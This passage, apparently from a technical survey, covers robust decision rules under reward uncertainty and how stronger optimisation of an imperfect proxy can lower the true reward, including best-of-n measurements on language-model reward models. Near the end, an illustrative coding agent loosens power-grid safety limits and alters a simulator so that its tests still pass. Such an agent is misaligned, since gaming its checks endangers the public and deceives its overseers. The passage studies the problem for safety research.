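where $r$ can be any function in the reward set and $g$ any achievable occupancy measure. It is as if an adversary saw the agent's policy and then chose the reward function that made it look worst. The method goes back and forth between the two:

1. Start with a short list of reward functions.
2. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the functions on the list.
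3. Search the whole reward set for the function that gives this policy the most regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the one found in step 2, stop. Otherwise add the function to the list and return to step 2.

In the four-plan table, a planner who starts with R1 alone picks C. She searches and finds that C has a regret of 24 under R3, so she adds R3 and picks B. B's regret under the remaining function, R2, is only 1, so she stops.

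Step 2 is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. Step 3 is much slower because it also involves finding the adversary's best policy. Regan and Boutilier found that an approximation to step 3 kept the error in minimax regret well under 10% on average.

Planners usually simplify long problems by working backwards one step at a time, but this doesn't work for regret. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to mow each of two identical lawns. Each mown lawn is worth 1 if the owner likes short grass and −1 if the owner dislikes it. If the robot mows only one lawn, its regret is 1 in either case, whereas mowing both or neither risks a regret of 2. A step-by-step calculation would let the owner dislike short grass on one lawn and like it on the other. Every policy would then have a maximum regret of 2, so hedging would appear to have no benefit.

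The same method shows which facts about the reward are worth learning. Regan and Boutilier simulated users who answered whether a particular reward was above a given number. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, a program that used minimax regret to choose its questions found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total length of their possible ranges, because most of the rewards had no effect on which policy was best.

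Policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than policies chosen by maximin. In a test on allocating computing resources between two servers, the regret-based program queried 12% of the state-action pairs, while the maximin-based program queried 68%. After the first few queries, the regret-based program even had better worst-case scores, because its queries were more useful.

### Utilities that fit someone's stated preferences

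In preference-robust optimisation, the reward set comes from what a person has said about her preferences, and the analyst then applies maximin. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) describes a 2015 model of this kind by Armbruster and Delage, who consider all utility functions that have certain general properties and agree with the person's choices between pairs of options. For example, the analyst might assume that more money is always better and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before.

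*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) explains how each choice narrows the set. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, then any utility function $u$ that represents her preferences must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[u(B)]\le\mathbb{E}[u(A)]$$

Suppose an analyst is choosing for a client whose utilities for prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars are 0, $x$ and 1. If each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, $x$ is at least 0.5. The analyst has to choose between a 65% chance of 100 dollars, which has an expected utility of 0.65, and a lottery with a 60% chance of 50 dollars and a 20% chance of 100. The lottery's expected utility is $0.6x+0.2$, which could be as low as 0.5, so he chooses the 65% chance. The client then tells him that she would rather have 50 dollars for certain than an 80% chance of 100. That raises the lower limit on $x$ to 0.8 and the lottery's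 worst case to 0.68, so he now chooses the lottery.

This approach assumes that the person has definite preferences that the analyst hasn't fully learned. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) distinguishes this case from one where she cannot compare the two prospects. The approach also assumes that her answers are consistent. If she contradicts herself, no function satisfies all the inequalities, so the reward set is empty. Long interviews tend to produce contradictions, so an analyst who wants a small reward set may have to allow for some error in the answers.

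### Planning for the tail of a posterior

An agent that has learned a probability distribution over reward functions, for example from human demonstrations, doesn't need to discard it to be cautious. Brown and colleagues have the agent maximise a blend of the average and the tail:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ of probability. The agent averages over the whole distribution at $\lambda=1$ and considers only the tail at $\lambda=0$. In the four-plan table with a 10% tail, the agent picks A for $\lambda$ below 0.56, D between 0.56 and 0.83, and B above 0.83.

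To find the best policy efficiently, Brown and colleagues use another formula for conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_\sigma\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\sigma-X)\bigr]\right)$$

For plan D with a 40% tail, the best $\sigma$ is 6. D falls short of this by 4 with probability 0.1, so the formula gives 6 − 0.4/0.4 = 5, as before. With a finite sample of reward functions, the problem becomes a linear program over occupancy measures. Maximising value at risk instead is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

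Brown and colleagues tested the method on a problem in which a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing cost little on average but could cost a lot, especially for old machines. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1% of outcomes. An agent that maximised the average never replaced anything, while one that considered only the tail always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave slightly lower average returns but much better returns in the tail.

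Their other test was a grid of white and red squares. A demonstrator had crossed only white squares, so the penalty for entering red ones was uncertain. An agent that considered only the worst 5% of its own return took a short cut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route crossed more of them. An agent that considered the worst 5% of its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red altogether, because a short cut would do much worse than the demonstration if the penalty for red was large.

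Both agents performed better, on average and in the tail, than a maximin method and a method that ignored risk. But Brown and colleagues measured performance using the same posterior that their agents had optimised, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when that posterior is wrong. They also say that their method doesn't guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends their method to problems with continuous states and actions in which the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the world.

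### Lower confidence bounds

When the error comes from limited data, an agent can be cautious about each option separately. It subtracts a margin from each option's estimate, larger where it has less data, to get a lower confidence bound, and picks the option with the highest bound. The bridge from the earlier shrinkage example has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 6, and the ferry has an estimate of 9 with a standard error of 1. With a margin of one standard error, the bounds are 6 and 8, so the planner picks the ferry.

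This rule has a better guarantee than the plug-in rule. Suppose each estimate $\hat R(a)$ is within a known margin $m_a$ of the true reward. Let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest lower bound, and $a$ any other option. Then

$$R(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat R(\hat a)-m_{\hat a}\;\ge\;\hat R(a)-m_a\;\ge\;R(a)-2m_a$$

The agent therefore does at most $2m_a$ worse than option $a$, however uncertain the remaining options are. If the best option has a margin of 0.5 and a little-tested one has a margin of 8, the agent loses at most 1. The plug-in rule could lose up to 8.5, because it might choose the little-tested option when that option's estimate is 8 too high and the best option's is 0.5 too low. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guaranteed limit on the loss depends only on how far the agent underestimates the best policy.

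The same idea works for an agent that must learn a long-run policy from a fixed set of past data, a problem called offline reinforcement learning. Jin, Yang and Wang analysed a method called pessimistic value iteration in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it values taking action $a$ in state $s$. It subtracts a penalty $m(s,a)$, which is larger where the agent has less data:

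$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-m(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the estimated immediate reward, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of that state. An agent that can collect new data often adds an uncertainty bonus to encourage exploration. An offline agent can't check whether an unfamiliar action is good, so it subtracts a similar uncertainty term and stays close to what the data cover. An agent with a human mentor could instead ask the mentor about the action.

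Jin, Yang and Wang prove a bound on the agent's regret without assuming that the data cover every situation well. But their bound is small only if the data cover the policy the agent is compared with. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this condition single-policy coverage and contrasts it with all-policy coverage, which requires good data on every policy. For a class of problems with a simple linear structure, Jin, Yang and Wang's bound is close to the best that any method could achieve.

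Like shrinkage, lower confidence bounds don't correct misspecification, but a planner who can bound the error from what the studies left out could add that bound to the margin. When the reward of each state and action has its own separate limits, maximin is simple, because the agent plans as if every reward were at its lower limit.

### What the axioms justify

Economists developed most of the theory behind cautious rules for ambiguity, a different kind of uncertainty. Under ambiguity, an agent knows how good each outcome is but doesn't know the probabilities of the states of the world.

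Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known justification of maximin in 1989. They kept most of the usual conditions on preferences but required independence only when the prize mixed into both options pays the same whatever happens. They also required that someone who is indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, suppose one bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. If the chance of heads could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, each bet has a worst-case average of 0.3, but owning half of each pays 0.5 for certain. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets their conditions acts as if she had a set of probability distributions and ranked each act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

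The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, doesn't focus entirely on the worst distribution. The agent gives each distribution $p_j$ a weight $\mu_j$ and ranks acts by

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p_j}[u]\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ curves downwards, so that a bad average under one distribution counts for more than an equally large gain under another.

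Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used a penalty. Their agent starts with one distribution $q$ that she thinks is roughly right. She imagines an adversary who can replace it with any distribution $p$, but who has to pay more the further $p$ is from $q$:

$$\min_p\Bigl\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(s)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Bigr\}=-\lambda\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\lambda}$$

A small $\lambda$ makes changes cheap for the adversary, so the agent is more cautious.

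*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) combines the penalty with maximin. The agent has a set $Q$ of plausible distributions but suspects that all of them are wrong. The adversary's penalty depends on how far its chosen distribution is from the nearest member of $Q$. If $Q$ contains one distribution, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the adversary can't leave $Q$, and this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The paper justifies the combined rule by starting with an incomplete ranking, in which one act is safely better than another only if it does at least as well under the penalised rule for every member of $Q$. The combined rule then fills in the missing comparisons cautiously.

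To apply these models to rewards, the planner can treat each candidate reward function as a state of the world and a plan's score under that function as its utility in that state. With the table's probabilities as $q$, Hansen and Sargent's rule picks plan B when $\lambda$ is 10, plan D when it is 2, and plan A when it is 0.5. When $\lambda=2$, the adversary responds to plan D by raising R3's probability from 10% to 45%. The smooth model gives the same rankings if $\phi(x)=-e^{-x/\lambda}$.

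The economists' formulas are easier to apply to uncertainty about reward functions than their justifications are. In the economists' theories, people reveal their attitudes by betting on events, such as a coin toss, that they will later observe. Nobody observes which reward function was true, so the corresponding bets are imaginary, like Houlding's gambles about apples and bananas. The theories also assume that a given outcome is equally good in every state, but here its value depends on which reward function is true. Treating the reward functions' scores as the outcomes avoids this problem only if the planner has already put the scores on a common scale.

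"Misspecification" in the title of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' paper means that the probability models are wrong, not that a proxy reward leaves something out. With the KL penalty, the adversary can't give any probability to a state that every member of $Q$ rules out, because the penalty would be infinite. The penalty therefore doesn't protect a planner who has never thought of R3. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that some people recommend sets of probabilities because the truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses. For rewards, a set helps only if it includes something close to the missing function.

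### What caution costs

Worst-case rules replace arguments about probabilities with arguments about which reward functions belong in the set. If the planner leaves R3 out, maximin picks D instead of A, and minimax regret picks C, the plan that could cause serious harm. If she includes R3, it has the same influence whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Deciding what to include therefore amounts to setting a probability threshold, though she doesn't have to state it.

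Large sets of reward functions also make agents timid, because almost any action is a disaster under some reward function. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also criticise the worst-case approach to lava because it makes a robot avoid any unfamiliar patch of red flooring. A vacuum cleaner that treats every new floor pattern as a possible hazard will leave a lot of dirt to prevent what would probably be a small mess at most. The same caution makes more sense for a car that encounters an unknown object in the road.

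A planner who uses minimax regret can abandon her own plan without a good reason. Suppose she has four plans, A to D, and C has to start on Monday while the others can wait until Tuesday. On Monday, she compares all four and decides to start B the next day. By Tuesday, C is no longer available, which changes her regrets, so she switches to D, although she knew on Monday that C would be gone. She could keep to B by still counting C when she calculates her regrets, but then a plan she can no longer choose would affect her decision.

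Conditional value at risk can cause a similar reversal. Suppose the planner will learn tomorrow whether R3 is true, and will choose plan A if it is. Today she averages over the worst 52% of probability and intends to choose plan D if R3 is false, because this scores 5.6 overall and choosing C scores 5.4. Once she knows R3 is false, plan C scores 6.2 over the worst 52% of the remaining probability and plan D scores 6.0, so she prefers C. In this example, the reversal happens only for tails between 50% and 55%. A planner who averages over all the functions and updates by Bayes' rule never reverses her plans in this way.

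Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is meant to avoid fixing the size of the set. As in his alternative to shrinkage, the planner states a requirement and picks the option that would still meet that requirement under the largest error in her estimate. Suppose her estimate is R1, but the true reward could be a blend of R1 and R3. If she requires a score of 5, plan B meets the requirement as long as R3's share of the blend is at most 33%. The limit is 25% for plan D and 17% for plan C, and plan A never meets the requirement, so she picks plan B. She would pick plan A if she required 3.5 and plan C if she required 8.

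The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich argues that this is a form of maximin, and that it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth. Plan B's tolerance of 33% doesn't help if R3 is true, because B then scores 1. Ben-Haim defends the method on the grounds that planners often know what result they need but not how wrong their estimates might be. I think Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the method still seems useful where a budget or legal limit sets the requirement and the planner has some reason to trust her estimate.

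### When the plug-in rule does as well or better

In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) compared cautious rules with the plug-in rule in a well-known economic model of a bus depot. Each month, the manager either maintains a bus or replaces its engine. Maintenance costs more as mileage rises, and he has to estimate future mileage. Blesch and Eisenhauer assumed that the rewards were known and only the mileage was uncertain, so their results concern errors in predicting outcomes, not errors in the reward function.

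Their cautious managers planned for the worst mileage pattern that the data didn't rule out at a chosen confidence level. For a bus with 75,000 miles, the plug-in manager chose maintenance over replacement 25% of the time, and a manager using 95% confidence chose it 43% of the time. When the true mileage pattern was the worst one allowed at 95% confidence, the plug-in rule did about 14% worse than its own prediction. But when the errors were moderate, it did better than both cautious rules tested. The rule built for 50% confidence did better than the plug-in rule only when the true pattern was worse than the worst one allowed at about 20% confidence, and the rule built for 95% did so only beyond 50%.

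Blesch and Eisenhauer then tested the rules on many possible mileage patterns, simulating new data for each. The best confidence level depended on how they judged the results:

| Standard for judging the rules | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance | 36% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 10% |
| Highest average performance, all patterns equally likely | 0% (the plug-in rule) |

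Even by the worst-case standard, a moderate amount of caution beat an extreme amount. One reason may be that Blesch and Eisenhauer's cautious rules let the worst mileage pattern differ between mileage levels, although a single pattern generated all the data. The managers were therefore preparing for combinations that could not occur, as in the step-by-step version of the lawn example. Blesch and Eisenhauer accepted this to make the problem solvable. They also raised the costs above the original estimates so that mileage would matter more, so the exact figures are a poor guide to real depots.

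Sometimes the cautious choice and the plug-in choice are the same. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a forecast and knows the utility of each action for each outcome. Full calibration means that whenever the forecast takes a particular value, outcomes match that value on average, which is very hard to achieve when forecasts have many dimensions. Decision calibration is much weaker. It requires only that, for each action, forecasts match outcomes on average over the cases in which the plug-in rule would take that action.

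Kiyani and colleagues prove that with decision calibration, no rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case than the plug-in rule. The core of the argument is short:

1. Utility is linear in the outcome, so only average outcomes matter. Within the cases where the plug-in rule takes a given action, calibration fixes that average. The rule's average utility is therefore what the forecasts imply, whatever else is true.
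2. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right. In that case, no other rule does better than the plug-in rule.
3. Every other rule therefore has at least one possible case in which it does no better than the plug-in rule always does.

They also tested forecasts that met only a weaker form of calibration, which standard training tends to produce. In a bike-rental problem, the agent had to choose among three staffing levels. On ordinary test data, the plug-in rule had an average utility of 0.474 and the cautious rule 0.463. When they changed the outcomes to hurt the plug-in rule as much as the calibration allowed, the plug-in rule scored 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412. Results for a housing investment problem were similar. In both problems, caution reduced utility slightly on ordinary data and increased it modestly when the outcomes were changed.

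The theorem concerns uncertain outcomes with known utilities, but it also covers an agent that forecasts the true reward of each option and picks the option with the highest forecast. For that agent, decision calibration implies that each option's forecast is right on average in the cases where the agent picks it. Raw noisy estimates usually fail this test because of the optimizer's curse, but shrunken estimates pass if the prior is right. Checking calibration requires some measurement of the true reward. For example, to learn whether the plug-in rule was safe, the hospital would have had to compare its forecasts with patients' health, not just their costs.

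## Why stronger optimisation can lower the true reward

An agent that compares a thousand plans optimises harder than one that compares ten. With an imperfect proxy, the true reward often rises at first and then falls as the agent searches harder. Searching past that peak is called over-optimisation. It would not occur if the proxy were the true reward, because extra search could then only help.

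Best-of-$n$ sampling makes the strength of optimisation easy to vary. The agent draws $n$ candidates at random from its base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $n=1$ it follows the base policy, and as $n$ grows it approaches the plug-in rule. Developers use this method with language models by having the model write $n$ answers to a question and scoring them with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

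The optimizer's curse doesn't explain why stronger optimisation can lower the true reward. If true rewards are normally distributed and every estimate has the same normal noise, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated, but choosing from more options still raises its true reward on average. The true reward falls only if the errors are of a more damaging kind.

### Rare but very large errors

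In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa argue that the right amount of optimisation depends on how common extreme errors are. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward $V$ and an independent error $X$.

Suppose $V$ has a standard normal distribution across the available options. If $X$ does too, the shrinkage formula applies with a weight of 0.5, so the average true reward is 5 at a proxy score of 10 and 10 at a score of 20. Now suppose $X$ instead follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often. The average true reward is then only about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.2 at a score of 20.

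The difference comes from how options most often reach a high score. With normal error, a score of 10 usually combines a true reward near 5 with an error near 5, because two such values together are much more likely than a single value near 10. With Student-t error, about one option in a thousand has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a true reward above 5. Nearly every option that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary true reward and an error near 10.

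With Student-t error, the implied true reward peaks at about 1.0, for scores between 3 and 4, then declines towards zero as the score rises. An agent that picks the best of 40 options typically gets a top score of around 4, close to the peak. If it picks the best of 1,000, the top score is above 10 about two times in three, so the agent usually ends up with a worse option by searching more.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$:

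$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that accepts a random option from those whose proxy reward is at least $c$. They prove what happens to the average true reward as $c$ rises, if the error is independent of the true reward:

- If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and extreme true rewards are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the average true reward falls back to the average over all options. The agent might as well have chosen at random.
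- If $P(X>c+1)/P(X>c)$ tends to zero, as it does for normal error, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

Some errors fall between these cases. If the error has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and true rewards are standard normal, the average true reward levels off at 1 as optimisation gets stronger.

Heavy-tailed error does much less damage if true rewards are heavy-tailed too. If both follow the same Student-t distribution, an option that scores 10 has a true reward of 5 on average, because the option is equally likely to be outstanding or to be ordinary with a huge error.

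Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and warn that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often are not. For example, suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost every option that scores 20 has a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error, so the implied true reward approaches 1 as the score rises. If the same normal error affected every option, a score of 20 would imply a true reward of 4.

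Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two small ones. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and used one of the reward models to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also ran a program that searches for strings with unusually high scores. The best string it found scored 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33.

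These results are consistent with light-tailed error, but the tests measured the tails of the proxy reward, not those of the error. Larger reward models, or rewards from other sources such as profits, could behave differently. The same paper proves that the usual penalty for moving away from a base policy can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Over-optimisation can also happen without extreme errors, if pursuing the proxy uses up something that matters. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalised this problem in 2020 with a model of constrained resources. Thomas and Kwa explain in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that they concentrated on independent error partly because earlier work had already formalised this problem.

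A town's budget shows how this works. Suppose the town has 12 million dollars to divide between roads, schools and flood defences. The true reward is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra million spent on the same thing adds less. The proxy includes roads and schools but leaves out flood defences. The town starts with 2 million each for roads and schools and 8 million for flood defences, and an agent then moves money to raise the proxy reward:

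| Roads | Schools | Flood defences | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | **4.16** |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first, raising the proxy reward also raises the true reward, because the town was spending too much on flood defences. The true reward peaks when all three get 4 million dollars. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true reward by a larger amount. Cutting flood defences from 1 million to 10,000 dollars raises the proxy reward by only 0.17 but lowers the true reward by 4.4. An official who checked only the first few changes would see both rewards rise and might conclude that the proxy was safe.

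The true reward falls in this way only if the omitted attribute matters, it draws on the same limited resource as the attributes in the proxy, and the agent can reduce it far enough. If the national government paid for flood defences from a separate budget, stronger optimisation by the town's agent would not harm them. If the law required the town to spend at least 4 million on them, the agent would stop at the best allocation.

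The size of the loss depends on how quickly the true reward drops as the attribute falls to zero. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss in this example could be arbitrarily large. If instead having no flood defences lowered the true reward by at most 1 point compared with spending 8 million on them, over-optimisation could never undo more than 1 point of the gains from roads and schools.

### Geometry and early stopping

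Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how over-optimisation begins when an agent acts repeatedly. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the entries in its occupancy measure, so we can picture each policy as a point and each reward function as the direction in which the return rises fastest. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

While the agent can move freely, it moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true reward as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the agent reaches a face of the feasible region, it can only move along that face, and the movement that raises the proxy reward may lower the true reward.

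Suppose a robot divides each hour between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and standing idle. Let $x$ be the share of time it spends in the kitchen and $y$ the share in the bedroom, so $x+y$ is at most 1. The proxy reward is $2x+y$ and the true reward is $x+2y$. The robot starts idle and follows the gradient of the proxy reward, adding two minutes in the kitchen for every minute in the bedroom. Both rewards rise until it has no idle time left, at $x=2/3$ and $y=1/3$. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from the bedroom to the kitchen. It ends up spending all its time in the kitchen, which raises the proxy reward from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 1.

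This geometry leads to an early-stopping rule. Suppose the agent knows only that the true reward's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If its next step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy's direction, that step is at most $\phi+\theta$ away from the true reward's direction. The step therefore can't lower the true reward as long as

$$\phi+\theta\le 90^\circ$$

and the agent should stop when no available step meets this condition. In the cleaning example, the two reward directions are 37 degrees apart. If the robot uses this figure for $\theta$, it can take steps up to 53 degrees from the proxy's direction. Its first steps are at 0 degrees, but sliding along the edge is at 72, so it stops at the best point on its path. If it knew that the true reward was within 10 degrees of the proxy, it could safely continue.

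The agent has to know $\theta$ to use the rule, and $\theta$, like a STARC distance, depends on the true reward. Stopping would also make the robot give up a third of a point if the proxy turned out to be right. The guarantee covers each step along a path, so it doesn't help a planner that jumps straight to the policy with the highest proxy reward.

### Measurements on language models

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to see the true reward, which is usually impossible. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton got around this in 2022 by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and trained proxies on its preferences. As summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence $K$ as the policy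 moved away from the base policy, and then declined.

For best-of-n sampling, the standard figure for this divergence is

$$K=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

so $K$ grows slowly with $n$. It is about 0.6 for 4 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.0 for 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues explain the square root with a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. They show that a policy at divergence $K$ from the base policy can gain at most $K/s+s\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $s$. The lowest of these limits, at $s=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is

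$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With four samples, this limit is 1.13 standard deviations. An agent that could see the true reward would gain 1.03, the same as the figure for the highest of four normal draws in the optimizer's curse. With a thousand samples, the limit is 3.4 and that agent would gain 3.2, so the limit is close to what perfect selection achieves.

The 2022 study also varied the amount of training data but found no clear rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one. A dataset of $M$ comparisons can contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the agent learns nothing about the rest. If a share $p$ of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is also at most

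$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

With $p=1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The recommended $K$ is roughly $\ln(pM)$, since less optimisation wastes some of the data and more risks over-optimising. For best-of-n, $n$ should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested the prediction on newer models. The gold reward came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy at any $n$.

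For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, the predicted form, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ accounted for 80.3% and 57.1%. A line in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%, and the difference from the predicted form was not statistically significant. The predicted form's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the preferences, although the fit was slightly worse.

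Compared with the 2022 work, the new study adds a rule for how much further developers can optimise when they collect more data. But it measures agreement with another reward model rather than with people, so it can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Finding the peaks also requires measuring the gold reward, and a developer without access to the true reward could easily choose an $n$ past the peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the reward model's errors dominate beyond about 64 to 256 samples, but the theory implies that the limit should depend on the amount of data.

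The theory explains why gains stop better than it explains why the true reward falls. For their proof, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy equal to the posterior mean, the corrected estimate that shrinkage produces. Stronger optimisation of this proxy can't lower the true reward on average, so the true reward levels off once the agent has used all the information in the data. This isn't guaranteed with a real reward model, because training may not shrink its errors correctly and the people making the comparisons may all overlook the same harm.

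### How much information a safe proxy needs

Regret measures only how far a result falls short of the best achievable one, so it doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues instead define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two kinds of ignorance. They scale the true reward to lie between −1 and 1.

- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with a randomly initialised, untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
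- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A highly capable robot of this kind might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.

In complex environments, $\bar V$ is expected to be close to zero and $V_0$ much higher. The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. An expected true reward below $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic.

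Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent for an energy grid shows how a competent agent could cause a catastrophe. Suppose its proxy reward penalises power cuts and failed simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes the tests. The proxy reward improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could forbid these two tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

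Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must carry. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

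$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\,d\!\left(V^\dagger,\;\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right),\qquad d(a,b)=a\log_2\frac ab+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here $d(a,b)$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability $a$ and one that lands heads with probability $b$. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are independent of what the agent can bring about. As before, the designer can't tailor the proxy to the environment.

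Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and the attainability is one in a million. Then

$$d(0.5,\,0.01)=0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33$$

and a safe proxy must carry at least 2.33 × 1,000,000, or about 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a special case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. With the numbers above, 1% of outcomes are safe, and the argument runs as follows:

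1. Sort all the outcomes at random into a million groups, then pick one group at random and let the agent attain only the outcomes in it. Each outcome is then attainable with probability one in a million.
2. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group this will be. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward in whichever group is attainable.
3. If the proxy carried no information about a group, the top outcome in that group would be safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits about the rewards in the group.
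4. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group says nothing about another. The designer can't save bits by making some groups safer than others either, because $d(a,b)$ curves upwards in $a$. The total is therefore at least 2.33 bits for each of the million groups.

In effect, the designer has to supply a contingency plan for every set of outcomes the agent might face.

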